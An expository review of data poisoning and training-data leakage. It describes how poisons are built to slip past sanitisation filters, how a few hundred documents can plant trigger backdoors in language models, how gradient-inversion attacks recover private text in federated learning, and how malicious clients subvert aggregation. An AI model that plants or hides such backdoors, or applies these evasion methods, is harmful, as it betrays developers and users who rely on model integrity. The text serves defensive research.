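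The paper's title describes the defence as provable, and the paper does prove a formula for ε when mixup is combined with Laplace noise. With four images per mixture, noise at a scale of 16 levels and one pass through CIFAR-10, the formula gives an ε of about 211, which is too large to usefully bound the effect of even one poisoned image. The formula also assumes that the pixel values of any two images differ by at most 1 in total, while those of real photographs can differ by hundreds. The method stopped the attacks that the researchers tried, but the proof does not guarantee that result.

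### Certifying a number of poisons

A certified defence calculates how much poisoned data it would take to change each of a model's answers. Borgnia and colleagues mention two approaches, one based on noise and one on splitting the data.

In Weber and colleagues' defence, the developer trains many models, each on a copy of the data with different random noise, and takes a majority vote. If the noise is Gaussian and 97.7% of the models vote for the correct label, the attacker has to move the training set by at least two standard deviations of the noise to overturn the majority. Altering k images by the same distance moves the set by only √k times that distance. The vote can therefore withstand just under 400 altered images if each is moved by a tenth of a standard deviation, but only three if each is moved by a full one. Noise in the pixels gives no such protection against false labels or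 newly added images.

In Levine and Feizi's method, the developer instead divides the records into slices, trains one model on each and again takes a vote. A fixed rule must assign the records, so that adding one does not move the others to different slices. Each poisoned record can then corrupt only the model trained on its slice, which changes at most one vote. If 180 of 200 models answer "cat" and 20 answer "dog", an attacker with 79 poisoned records can reduce the majority to 101 against 99 but cannot overturn it. The certificate holds however the attacker designs the poisoned records, and it requires no noise.

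PATE relies on the same kind of vote, which is why it resisted backdoors without noise in the experiments by Razmi and colleagues. The 500 patched images were spread across 200 teachers, so each teacher's slice of the data held only about two. A certificate would not have covered an attack that could reach almost every slice, but two patched images were apparently too few to plant the backdoor in most teachers.

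Splitting the data reduces accuracy because each model learns from so little of it. A developer would need at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the records, to certify even a unanimous answer against 250 poisoned records.

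## Whether detection works against an attacker who expects it

Detectors flag unusual data, so an attacker who expects one can try to make the poisoned data look ordinary. Critics conclude that detectors stop only careless attackers. Supporters reply that blending in weakens the attack, because a poisoned example that closely resembles honest data usually has much the same effect on a model. A third group would rather control where the data comes from than judge it by its appearance.

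### Poisons designed to pass a filter

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters against an attacker who knew about them. Two drop examples far from the average of their class. Of the other three, one drops examples far from their five nearest neighbours, another drops those that do not fit the main directions of variation in the data, and the third drops those that a model trained on all the data gets most wrong. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of every class, while the attacker added poisoned examples equal to at most 3% of the clean data.

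Every older attack tested failed against these filters because its inventors had not planned for a defence, but the new attacks got through. The table shows the error rates of simple classifiers trained on data with 3% poisons, after filtering with whichever filter worked best.

| Task | Error without poisons | Error with poisons, after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Spam or legitimate email | 3% | 24% |
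| Positive or negative film review | 12% | 29% |
| Photograph of a dog or a fish | 1% | 8% |

Some filters failed because the attacker placed many poisoned data points close together. Suppose a hospital drops any record that is far from its five nearest neighbours. A single false 90-day stay has no near neighbours, so the filter removes it. But six identical false stays each have five neighbours at distance zero, so the filter keeps them all. A check for near-duplicates might expose such clusters, but it was not among the five filters. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend this check for other reasons.

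The filter that looks for errors has a different weakness, because it relies on a model trained on the tampered data. Once the poisoned examples have changed that model enough, it fits them well, and the filter no longer counts them as errors.

The image attack by Geiping and colleagues, described in the previous section, got past a filter without any special effort to evade it. In the trained model's activations, the poisoned images lay about as far from the class average as clean ones. In this test, 2,000 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in one class were poisoned. When the filter deleted 500 images from the class, 248 were poisoned, compared with about 200 expected from random deletion. When it deleted 1,000, 467 were poisoned, compared with about 400 expected from random deletion, and more than 1,500 poisoned images remained.

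Both tests are now several years old and neither involved a language model, but an attack from 2025 did. According to Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Bouaziz and colleagues taught a language model to give chosen responses to specific prompts that never appeared in its training data. A developer who searched the data for the trigger would find nothing. Souly and colleagues conclude that filtering alone may not rule out a backdoor. Scanning the finished model is not fully reliable either, since scanners can miss a trigger that is a topic instead of a fixed phrase.

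### What evasion costs the attacker

A filter can limit the damage even when every poisoned example gets past it, as the hospital's cutoff did by letting through a false stay of 14 days but not one of 90. Koh and colleagues call it essential to limit each example's distance from its class average, because otherwise an attacker could change the model arbitrarily. The benefit varies greatly with the data. Their attack hardly raised the error rate when the task was to tell handwritten ones from sevens, which agrees with an earlier proof by Steinhardt and colleagues that such filters protect that dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that the number of features and the separation between the classes may explain such differences.

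Koh and colleagues also gave their attacker knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, because they want a defence to hold even against a well-informed attacker. When the defender trained the model slightly differently from how the attacker expected, most of the filters did no better, but the one that looks for errors reduced the damage significantly. A developer who keeps the training procedure secret therefore gains some protection, but loses it if the procedure becomes known.

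Backdoors require less knowledge. Koh and colleagues were trying to raise the error rate on all inputs, which means changing much of what the model has learned, while a backdoor changes only how the model responds to a trigger. They point out that two early backdoor attacks worked without knowing which model the defender would use, and that one of them also worked without any knowledge of the training data.

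Geiping and colleagues tested how well poisoning works when the attacker guesses the wrong type of neural network. In a benchmark with smaller pixel changes than in their main experiments, poisoned images designed with one type of network succeeded 45% of the time against that type, 36% against a similar type and 8% against a very different one. Designing the images with all three types raised success against the very different type to 35%. The team also attacked a Google service that trains models without revealing how. The resulting model gave the target image the attacker's label in one of five runs, but ranked that label among its top five predictions in every run.

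Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. The fastest attack by Koh and colleagues took 27 seconds to raise the spam classifier's error rate to 17%. Geiping and colleagues could poison ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, in less than four hours on a graphics processor. They estimate that an earlier method would have taken more than 500 days.

### The 250-document study

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of a language model's training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, poisoned 0.1% of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. Under this assumption, larger models are harder to poison because their developers train them on more text.

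Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in October 2025 by training models of four sizes from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions. They ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

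| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | About 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | About 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | About 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | About 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This behaviour is harmless, and researchers can measure it without first training the model to follow instructions. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the outputs, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

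With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, but 100 were not enough. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they were no harder to poison. Models of all sizes also acquired the backdoor after training on a similar number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that more clean text dilutes the poisoned documents, but that larger models may offset this by learning from fewer examples.

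The researchers found the same pattern with other backdoors. In one experiment, they continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required.

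### What later training did to the backdoors

Developers train a language model further before they release it, to make it helpful and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not put the models from the 250-document experiment through realistic safety training, so it is unclear whether those backdoors would have survived. They did test later training on their other backdoors:

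- **Pythia, switching to German.** At least 1,700 further training steps on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Teaching the model to answer German questions in English then brought the success rate close to zero.
- **GPT-3.5 Turbo, switching to German.** About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate to below 30%.
- **Llama 3.1, answering harmful requests.** When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples afterwards reduced the success rate to almost zero.

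Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour itself worked best against the two language-switching backdoors. A developer can do the same for harmful requests, since safety training already covers them, but is less likely to do it for a behaviour nobody has thought of. In earlier work, Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors survived later training in models with up to 7 billion parameters, while backdoors that switch off refusals mostly did not. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors survived more often in larger models, but they had planted theirs during fine-tuning.

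The result has other limits. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. A more complicated behaviour, such as sabotaging a task only in certain circumstances, might take more examples to teach. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, so the news site ExecutiveGov overstates the result when it says 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size". The Decoder adds that attackers still have to get their documents into the training data.

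The experiments also measured how many poisoned documents a model has to be trained on for the attack to work, which is different from how many an attacker has to write. The documents contained long runs of random tokens, which are easy to spot, and a filter for unpredictable text would probably catch most of them. An attacker who expected such a filter would have to write more natural text.

### The arithmetic of rare poisons

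Suppose a developer collects 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned. At 2,600 tokens each, that is about as much text as the largest model in the study was trained on. If a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones, it removes 225 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones.

Only about one in 445 flagged documents is poisoned. That would be a serious problem if a person had to investigate each one, but a developer can delete them all and lose only 0.1% of the data. If the collection grew to 10 billion documents and still contained 250 poisons, only about one in 44,000 flagged documents would be poisoned, but the share of clean data lost would be the same.

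However, the loss may be uneven. Honest data contains many oddities, so a filter for unpredictable text might delete a lot of computer code or writing in rare languages.

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were not enough to plant the backdoor, so the remaining 25 would almost certainly fail if they were of the same kind. But an attacker who expects the filter can write more. The table shows how many would get through.

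| Poisoned documents written | Left if the filter catches 50% | Left if it catches 90% | Left if it catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 125 | 25 | 2 or 3 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 1,250 | 250 | 25 |
| 25,000 | 12,500 | 2,500 | 250 |

A filter that catches 90% of an attacker's documents forces the attacker to write ten times as many to get the same number through. This gives people more chances to notice the attack, though it doesn't make it impossible. If the attacker writes only 250 documents, even a filter that catches 60% would leave 100, and an attack with 100 failed.

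A filter can miss fewer poisoned examples in fine-tuning data before an attack succeeds. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to German more than 80% of the time after fine-tuning on 50 to 90 poisoned examples, and 20 were enough in one test with a higher learning rate. An attack might therefore still work if a filter missed 25 poisoned examples.

The 90% figure is also an assumption, and attackers will try to lower it. The image filter that Geiping and colleagues tested deleted 10% of a class and caught about 12% of the poisons. A text filter that performed as badly would leave about 219 of the 250 documents. A filter that catches 90% of poisons on average might also catch all of them in nine attacks and none in the tenth, because one attacker's documents tend to resemble each other.

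That resemblance can also help the defender. If a person confirms that one document is poisoned and identifies the trigger, a search for the trigger will find the others. Souly and colleagues think defenders also have an advantage because the attacker has to choose the poisons first, and the developer can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards. The developer can also search old data with a scanner invented later, though this helps less if users have already downloaded the model by then.

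### Treating poisoning as a supply-chain problem

Some experts would rely less on detection. Geiping and colleagues argue that neither human reviewers nor outlier filters can reliably find well-made poisons, and that the best remedy is to secure the whole data pipeline. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners likewise say that developers must ultimately treat poisoning as a supply-chain problem. The strongest argument for this view is that making a poison look ordinary does not help an attacker who cannot put it into the dataset.

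Hashes protect data against later changes. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single pixel of an image changes its code, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. The agencies recommend that whoever compiles a list of web images also publish each image's hash. Anyone who downloads the images can then recompute the hashes and discard the files that don't match. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its images, however natural the replacements look.

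Digital signatures and access control protect the data once a developer has it. The agencies recommend a signed database in which people add new entries instead of overwriting old ones and sign each change they make. The training program checks the database's certificate before every run and stops if the check fails. An insider then can't alter a record unnoticed, and anyone who later finds poisoned data can use the log to trace its source.

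These measures work best when the developer knows the suppliers. A hospital that trains on its own records can control who edits them. A company that buys fine-tuning examples from contractors can require each contractor to sign their work. A dishonest contractor can still sign a poisoned example, but the company can then trace and remove everything else that contractor supplied.

Web data is harder to protect. A hash shows that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the file was harmless to begin with. If an attacker posts a poisoned page before the curator visits it, the page will pass every later check. Checking hashes also excludes files with harmless changes. When a website recompresses a photograph, the picture looks the same but the hash is different, so the downloader loses a harmless example.

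Pages that a program collects directly from the web usually have no trusted original to compare them with. The agencies acknowledge this and add that legitimate pages can change by any amount between visits, so a large change is not a reliable warning sign. They suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, which would force the attacker to control many sites. The same rule applied to text would discard anything published in only one place, including much original writing.

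Wikipedia could randomise the order in which it copies pages for its snapshots, or freeze edits long enough for editors to review them. Both would give people more time to find a malicious edit, but the agencies admit that reviewers may miss a subtle one. An attacker may also need much less text than they could alter. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker might be able to alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. That is more than 1,000 times the share that the 250 documents had in the largest model's training data.

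The agencies also advise developers to add more clean data so that it outnumbers the poisons and the model "forgets" them. That advice looks weaker since the 250-document study, which appeared five months later. In the study, mixing in 20 times as much clean text for a larger model did not prevent the backdoor. Clean training after the last poison did weaken some backdoors, so it may be better to save the most trusted data for the end of training.

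Recording where data came from can also make a filter more useful. In the example with 100 million documents, a website with 250 clean pages would usually have no false flags. If the filter flagged 225 of them, the developer could be almost certain that something was wrong and remove all 250. An attacker could avoid this by spreading the pages over 250 websites, but would then need access to all of those sites.

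The agencies advise organisations that cannot check web-crawled data properly not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust. A hospital with enough records of its own loses little by following that advice. The developer of a general-purpose language model has no comparable substitute for the web. The agencies ask such developers to filter as well as they can and, ideally, to publish test results showing that their filters work. Those results will be of little use unless the tests include attackers who know how the filter works.

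## Whether model updates reveal the data behind them

Federated learning keeps records on the computers that already hold them, but each computer sends out an update computed from its records. McMahan and colleagues expected an update to contain much less information than the data. That is often true when the update is computed from many records, but an update computed from a single record can contain every number in that record. Researchers have since also recovered images and text from updates that combine many records.

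### How an update can contain a record

The first layer of many neural networks works like the hospital formula, with weights in place of w and a bias in place of b, so the division that recovered a patient's 3 admissions works there too. The gradient for each weight is the input times a number s, which measures how the error changes when the formula's output changes. The gradient for the bias is s alone, so s cancels:

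weight gradient / bias gradient = (s × input) / s = input

Suppose the hospital now predicts a stay from three numbers, with the formula stay = 0.5 × admissions + 0.5 × medicines + 1 × chronic conditions + b, with b = 0. Patient A has 3 earlier admissions, takes 5 medicines and has 2 chronic conditions. The formula predicts 6 days, but the patient stayed 9, so s = 2 × (6 − 9) = −6. The weight gradients are −18, −30 and −12. Anyone who divides them by −6 gets back 3, 5 and 2.

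Averaging over two patients spoils this calculation.

| | Admissions, medicines, conditions | Weight gradients | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | (3, 5, 2) | (−18, −30, −12) | −6 |
| Patient B | (1, 3, 4) | (2, 6, 8) | 2 |
| Average | | (−8, −12, −2) | −2 |

Dividing the averages gives (4, 6, 1), which describes neither patient. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) shows that the result is always a combination of the inputs whose coefficients add up to 1. Here it is 1.5 times patient A minus 0.5 times patient B.

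But a real layer contains hundreds of such formulas, called neurons, and each mixes the patients in different proportions. Suppose another neuron has the same s for both patients, so its gradients give the halfway point, (2, 4, 3). Both patients must lie on the straight line through the two mixtures. Only six points on that line have non-negative whole-number coordinates, so the attacker has narrowed the two records to six candidates.

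### Searching for data that fit

Zhu and colleagues took a more general approach in 2019. Their attacker starts with a random image and label, computes the gradient they would produce, and measures its distance from the real gradient. The attacker then repeatedly adjusts the image and label to reduce that distance until the two gradients nearly match.

In 2020, Geiping, Bauermeister and two co-authors improved the search that reconstructs photographs from gradients. They compared only the gradients' directions, not their lengths, and penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels because most photographs are fairly smooth.

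Text is harder to recover this way than images are, because an attacker can adjust a pixel gradually but can't move gradually from one word to another. A photograph is also still recognisable if its colours are slightly wrong, while a phone number with one wrong digit is useless.

DAGER (Petrov et al., 2024) uses a language model's fixed vocabulary to recover text from its gradients. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is called the hidden dimension. The gradients of an early layer are mixtures of the lists for the tokens in the batch, just as the hospital gradients were mixtures of patients. If the batch has fewer tokens than the hidden dimension, these mixtures cover only a small part of the space of possible lists. DAGER checks which vocabulary tokens lie in that part, then uses the next layer to test how they fit together into sentences.

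Once the number of tokens in the batch reaches the hidden dimension, the slice fills the whole space and every token passes the check. Pythia-160M, a small open language model, has a hidden dimension of 768, so 48 sentences of 16 tokens are enough to reach this limit. Averaging over many examples therefore seemed to protect text. An average over several clients contains even more tokens, and there was no obvious way to separate the sentences.

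### Recovering text from one client's update

Two attacks from 2026 improve on DAGER. Both assume that the server follows the rules but studies the update it receives from one client.

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) looks for a small set of sentences whose gradients add up to the observed one. It first lists likely tokens and assembles them into candidate sentences. It then picks the candidate whose gradient best fits the observed one, subtracts that candidate's contribution, and looks for the next. Removing this last stage worsened the results more than removing any other part.

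*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same thin slice as DAGER but replaces the yes-or-no check with a distance. It starts from random lists of numbers, moves them gradually towards the slice in up to 15 layers at once, and then picks the nearest real tokens. Small errors in the gradient therefore shift the answer a little instead of making every token fail the check.

The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which measure how many tokens the recovered and original texts share, regardless of order, on a scale from 0 to 100. LAMP is an older attack that uses a language model to help search for matching gradients.

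| Attack | Model | Texts in the update | Score | Older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Li | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 8 film reviews of up to 512 tokens | 88.4 | 69.3 (DAGER) |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Gemma-3, 4 billion | 8 passages of 16 tokens | 92.2 | 85.8 (DAGER) |
| Kalikman and colleagues | EmbeddingGemma, 300 million | 16 passages of 16 tokens | 60.3 | 23.3 (LAMP) |

An attack can score highly without recovering the exact text, since the right words can be in the wrong order. For the eight film reviews, ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring tokens, was 73.5 for the new attack and 39.2 for DAGER. EmbeddingGemma is harder to attack because every token affects the representation of every other token. In Gemma-3, each token affects only those after it, so the attacker can recover a passage one token at a time.

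### One client reading the others' sentences

Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, consider an attacker with less access, who is another participant. This client never sees anyone else's update, but it receives the shared model before and after each round. The difference between the two models, divided by the step size, is the average gradient. The client subtracts its own gradient to get the average of the others.

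The attacker then works through four stages:

1. **Find the tokens.** In models such as Pythia, each token has its own row of input parameters, and the row's gradient is zero if the token was not in the data. In one test, this revealed 866 of the 921 tokens that the other clients had used, with no false ones.
2. **Build sentences.** A separate set of output parameters records what the model had just read before each token. The program uses this to judge which token probably comes next, and also prefers fluent text.
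3. **Check them.** If a sentence was in the data, its gradient should appear in the average at the same strength for several of its tokens. The program rejects candidates that fail this test.
4. **Subtract and repeat.** The program removes the gradients of the confirmed sentences, which makes the remaining ones easier to find.

In one case Shrikanth and colleagues describe, four other clients each trained Pythia-160M on 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens. The average of their updates covered about 2,000 tokens, over DAGER's limit of 768. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and seven more passes brought the total to 100, or 78%, with no false ones. Across their tests with up to four times as many tokens as the hidden dimension, they report recovering up to 80.2% of the sentences.

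They also attacked emails from Enron and recovered phone numbers, a street address and a remark about a doctor's appointment. The attack took 11 to 19 minutes on one graphics processor for averages over 64 sentences.

DAGER and two other attacks recovered no exact sentences in any of the tests, but that comparison is somewhat unfair to DAGER. It cannot recover the last token of a sentence, because the model predicts that token but never takes it as input. DAGER therefore scores zero even when it recovers every other token.

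The perfect precision also depends on short sentences. When Shrikanth and colleagues raised the maximum length to 64 tokens, 80% of the sentences the program accepted were correct, and at 96 tokens, 67% were.

### When the attack would work in practice

The client attack needs gradients for all the model's parameters, including those for individual tokens. Developers who fine-tune large language models often freeze the original parameters and train a small set of added ones, called an adapter. The updates then lack the token gradients that the attack starts from. Training all the parameters is more plausible for small models.

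The attack also requires the server to combine the updates in a simple way. It recovered 101 sentences instead of 100 when the server weighted clients by how much data they had, as standard federated averaging does, but it recovered none under FedAdam. FedAdam rescales each parameter's change according to the size of its gradients, so the first update reveals roughly the sign of each gradient but not its size. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

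The full attack also works only on models whose layers run their two main parts side by side, as in Pythia and GPT-J. In many other models, including GPT-2 and Mistral, one part runs after the other. Across all tests on GPT-2, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences, 38 of them correct. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32 sentences.

Finally, the attacker has to see the shared model both before and after a round. A hospital or bank that takes part in every round sees both versions, but a phone that joins only once may never receive the second. The attack is therefore much better suited to a few institutions fine-tuning a small text model together than to a phone keyboard. All the tests used research datasets, so they do not show how often deployed systems meet these conditions.

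### More local training

Each of a client's local gradient steps starts from slightly different parameters, but the server has only the parameters from before the first step and after the last. An attacker who treats the whole change as one gradient therefore introduces some error.

Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, reduce this error by guessing a curved path between the two points and averaging the gradient at seven places along it. They attacked small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs. Converting their scores into brightness levels, on a scale from 0 to 255, gives these typical errors per pixel:

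| Local steps | Attack by Geiping, Bauermeister and co-authors | Ghosh and Bhattacharya |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 levels | 12 levels |
| 250 | 62 levels | 18 levels |

More local training made the pictures worse, but even after 250 steps the new attack did better than the older one did after 100.

Text was even easier to recover after local training. Li and Li attacked GPT-2 after a client had trained it on film reviews, and scored 99.1 after two passes through the data and 95.7 after twenty. A smaller step size made the attack easier because the parameters stayed closer to their starting values. Li and Li do not say how many reviews the client had, so this result is hard to compare with their other tests.

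Shrikanth and colleagues report that their client attack worked equally well across 20 combinations of local steps and step sizes. This is surprising because their method assumes that each client computes a single gradient from the shared parameters.

### Larger groups

Averaging updates over more data reduces how much an attacker can recover. When the average covered 512 sentences of up to 8 tokens each, the client attack recovered about 42% of them. It made little difference whether the sentences came from many clients with a few each or from four clients with 128 each. The number of recovered sentences approached zero as the averages grew to a maximum of about 65,000 tokens.

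Federated training on phones usually involves far more data than this. If 50 phones each train on 600 examples, one round covers 30,000. Three hospitals that each send a gradient from 32 sentences have much less protection.

The limit on DAGER rises with the model's hidden dimension, which is 768 for Pythia-160M and 4,096 for GPT-J. So a group large enough to protect the text when training a small model may be too small for a larger one.

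### Compression and secure aggregation

Clients can compress their updates by storing each number less precisely. Kalikman and colleagues tested a common 16-bit format in place of the usual 32 bits. The DAGER attack's score fell to zero, but their own attack's score fell only from 99.1 to 94.5 on Gemma-3. They left stronger compression, such as sending only part of the gradient, for future work.

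Secure aggregation would stop a server from attacking one client's update directly, but Shrikanth and colleagues' attacker does not need individual updates. If patients A and B were at different hospitals, secure aggregation would hide the gradients −18 and 2 but still reveal their sum, −16. It would also reveal the other sums, which are enough to find the line on which both patients lie. The server could also run the client attack on the sum.

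Secure aggregation still forces the server to attack the whole group at once, but none of these researchers measured how much that helps.

In the Decepticons attack, a server that breaks the rules sends clients a model with the attention layers switched off, so that their updates reveal the text more directly. Bouros and Liavas note that such attacks can recover much more than passive ones, but that clients who inspect the model might notice the change.

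### Noise

Shrikanth and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the gradients and recovered no sentences at any noise level they tried. Clipping alone had no effect, and they still recovered 100 of 128 sentences. But they clipped the combined gradient, which only rescales it, whereas DP-SGD clips each example's gradient separately.

A defence that reduces one attack's score to zero may not stop a newer attack. The DAGER attack also failed at every noise level that Kalikman and colleagues tested, but their own attack did not. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for Gemma-3 on passages of 16 tokens.

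| Standard deviation of the noise | DAGER, 1 passage | New attack, 1 passage | New attack, 8 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 19.4 |

Noise and averaging work well together because averaging eight passages cuts each one's contribution to an eighth of its gradient, while the noise stays the same size. A reconstruction that scores near 20 may also reveal very little. On EmbeddingGemma, LAMP scored about 23 on 16 passages both with and without noise, so it was probably matching mostly common words.

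Li and Li found a steeper decline with GPT-2. When they attacked single film reviews, the attack's score fell from 78.1 at a noise level of 0.00001 to 26.7 at 0.0001 and 9.6 at 0.0005. The same amount of noise can affect models differently because their gradients differ in size.

None of these experiments combined the noise with per-example clipping and a calculation of ε, so they show how well particular attacks worked, not what a differential privacy guarantee would prevent. Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues did use DP-SGD, on BERT and GPT-2, in *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models* (2025). They argue that reconstruction attacks are better than membership inference for comparing amounts of noise in language models, because membership inference works poorly unless a model has overfitted its training data.

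Developers may be able to add more noise than the attacks have been tested against. Kalikman and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 on a multiple-choice quiz and found that its accuracy hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level in their attack tests.

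## Whether federated learning makes poisoning easier

A developer who pools data can search it for poisoned records before training. In federated learning, the server receives only updates and cannot check that a client computed its update from real data. Critics conclude that federated learning lowers the risk of leakage but raises the risk of poisoning. Its defenders reply that the server can limit each client's influence, and that few attackers could control enough clients to do much harm.

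### What a malicious client can do

Raj P V and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a client's records, and the client's software then computes an update from them as usual. A dishonest employee could do this without touching the software. Attackers may also have aims other than causing errors in general. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who change the sex or race in their records so that the shared model treats those groups differently.

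In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's computer and alters the update itself, so the update need not be one that any real data could produce. The three hospitals in the earlier example sent w = 2.18, 1.99 and 2.06, with weights of 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If the smallest hospital, which has a single patient, sends 20 instead of 2.18, the weighted average rises from 2.06 to 5.03.

In 2020, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this kind of scaling to plant backdoors in an attack known as model replacement. Some of their triggers were natural features, such as a car being green, so the attacker could set off the backdoor without altering an image. They also designed a version that kept the malicious update close enough to normal to get past anomaly detectors.

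Federated averaging has a further weakness, because the server weights clients by how much data they claim to have. If four hospitals with 100 records each report honestly and a fifth claims 9,600, the fifth gets 96% of the weight.

Clients also receive the updated model after each round, so an attacker can see whether the last attempt worked and adjust the next one. An outsider who poisons a web page usually gets no such feedback until the developer releases the finished model.

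These are disadvantages compared with pooling the same records in one place. It is less clear that federated learning is easier to poison than training on data scraped from the web, since anyone can publish a web page but a hospital network can choose its members.

### Robust aggregation

Li and colleagues cite a proof by Blanchard and colleagues that no fixed weighted average can withstand even one client that sends whatever it likes. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outlying updates. Four rules are common:

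- The coordinate-wise median takes each parameter separately and uses the middle value.
- The trimmed mean also takes each parameter separately. It drops a set share of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.
- Krum looks at whole updates. For each one, it adds up the distances to the nearest other updates, then keeps the update with the smallest total and discards all the others.
- Clipping shortens any update that exceeds a length limit, then averages them all.

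Suppose five clients send updates for a single parameter. Four honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and an attacker sends 100. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values, and the clipping limit is 1.5. With five clients and one expected attacker, Krum adds up each update's distances to its two nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest total. The totals are 0.1 for each update of 1.0, 0.2 each for 0.9 and 1.1, and 197.9 for the attacker's update, so it keeps 1.0. The last column shows the results if the attacker sends 1.3 instead.

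| Rule | Result if the attacker sends 100 | Result if the attacker sends 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.8 | 1.06 |
| Clipping, then mean | 1.1 | 1.06 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The honest average is 1.0, so every rule stops the crude attack, which sends 100. The modest attack, which sends 1.3, is harder to stop. An honest hospital with slightly sicker patients might well send the same value, so there is no good reason for a filter to reject it, and clipping leaves it unchanged. The trimmed mean gives the same result for 1.3 as for 100, because it drops the highest and lowest values whatever their size.

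If a second attacker replaces one of the honest clients that sent 1.0 and also sends 1.3, the median rises to 1.1. Under Krum, the two identical updates are now each other's nearest neighbours, so the total for 1.3 ties with that for 1.0. Krum's guarantee requires more than 2m + 2 clients when m of them are malicious, so five clients are enough for one attacker but not for two.

Small shifts also add up across a large model. Changing a million parameters by 0.01 each moves the model as far, in straight-line distance, as changing one parameter by 10. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this to attack the median of means, a rule that averages clients' updates in random groups and takes the median of the group averages. Two malicious clients out of 20 planted a backdoor that worked 99.8% of the time.

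### Honest clients that look like attackers

Suppose the fifth client is an honest children's hospital whose patients recover quickly, and it sends −0.5. The median and Krum still give 1.0, as they did when an attacker sent 100. Plain averaging would have given 0.7 because it includes the hospital's update. If the hospital's update is excluded every round, the shared model learns almost nothing from the hospital and will predict badly for its patients.

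Attackers may even look more normal than honest clients. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that honest updates can be scattered because the clients' data differ, while attackers who work together can send updates that cluster tightly. A program that trusts tight clusters may then keep the attackers and discard the honest clients.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much robust rules reduce a model's performance when nobody attacks. On CIFAR-10, plain averaging reached 82.0% accuracy, the trimmed mean 81.2%, Krum 73.5% and the median 62.1%. They also trained a model to recommend news articles to users with different reading habits. Averaging achieved an AUC of 0.652, compared with 0.541 for the median and 0.529 for Krum. Random guessing scores 0.5, so using either rule instead of averaging would have lost most of the benefit of training.

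Uneven data can also hide an attack. Li and colleagues explain that statistical filters rely on honest updates being similar, so when honest updates differ, a small malicious change is hidden among the natural differences. The effect varies by filter. When Fenaux and colleagues distributed CIFAR-10 unevenly among 20 clients, the number of attackers needed to beat a filter called Multi-Metrics fell from four to two, while the number needed to beat another, FLAME, rose from two to four.

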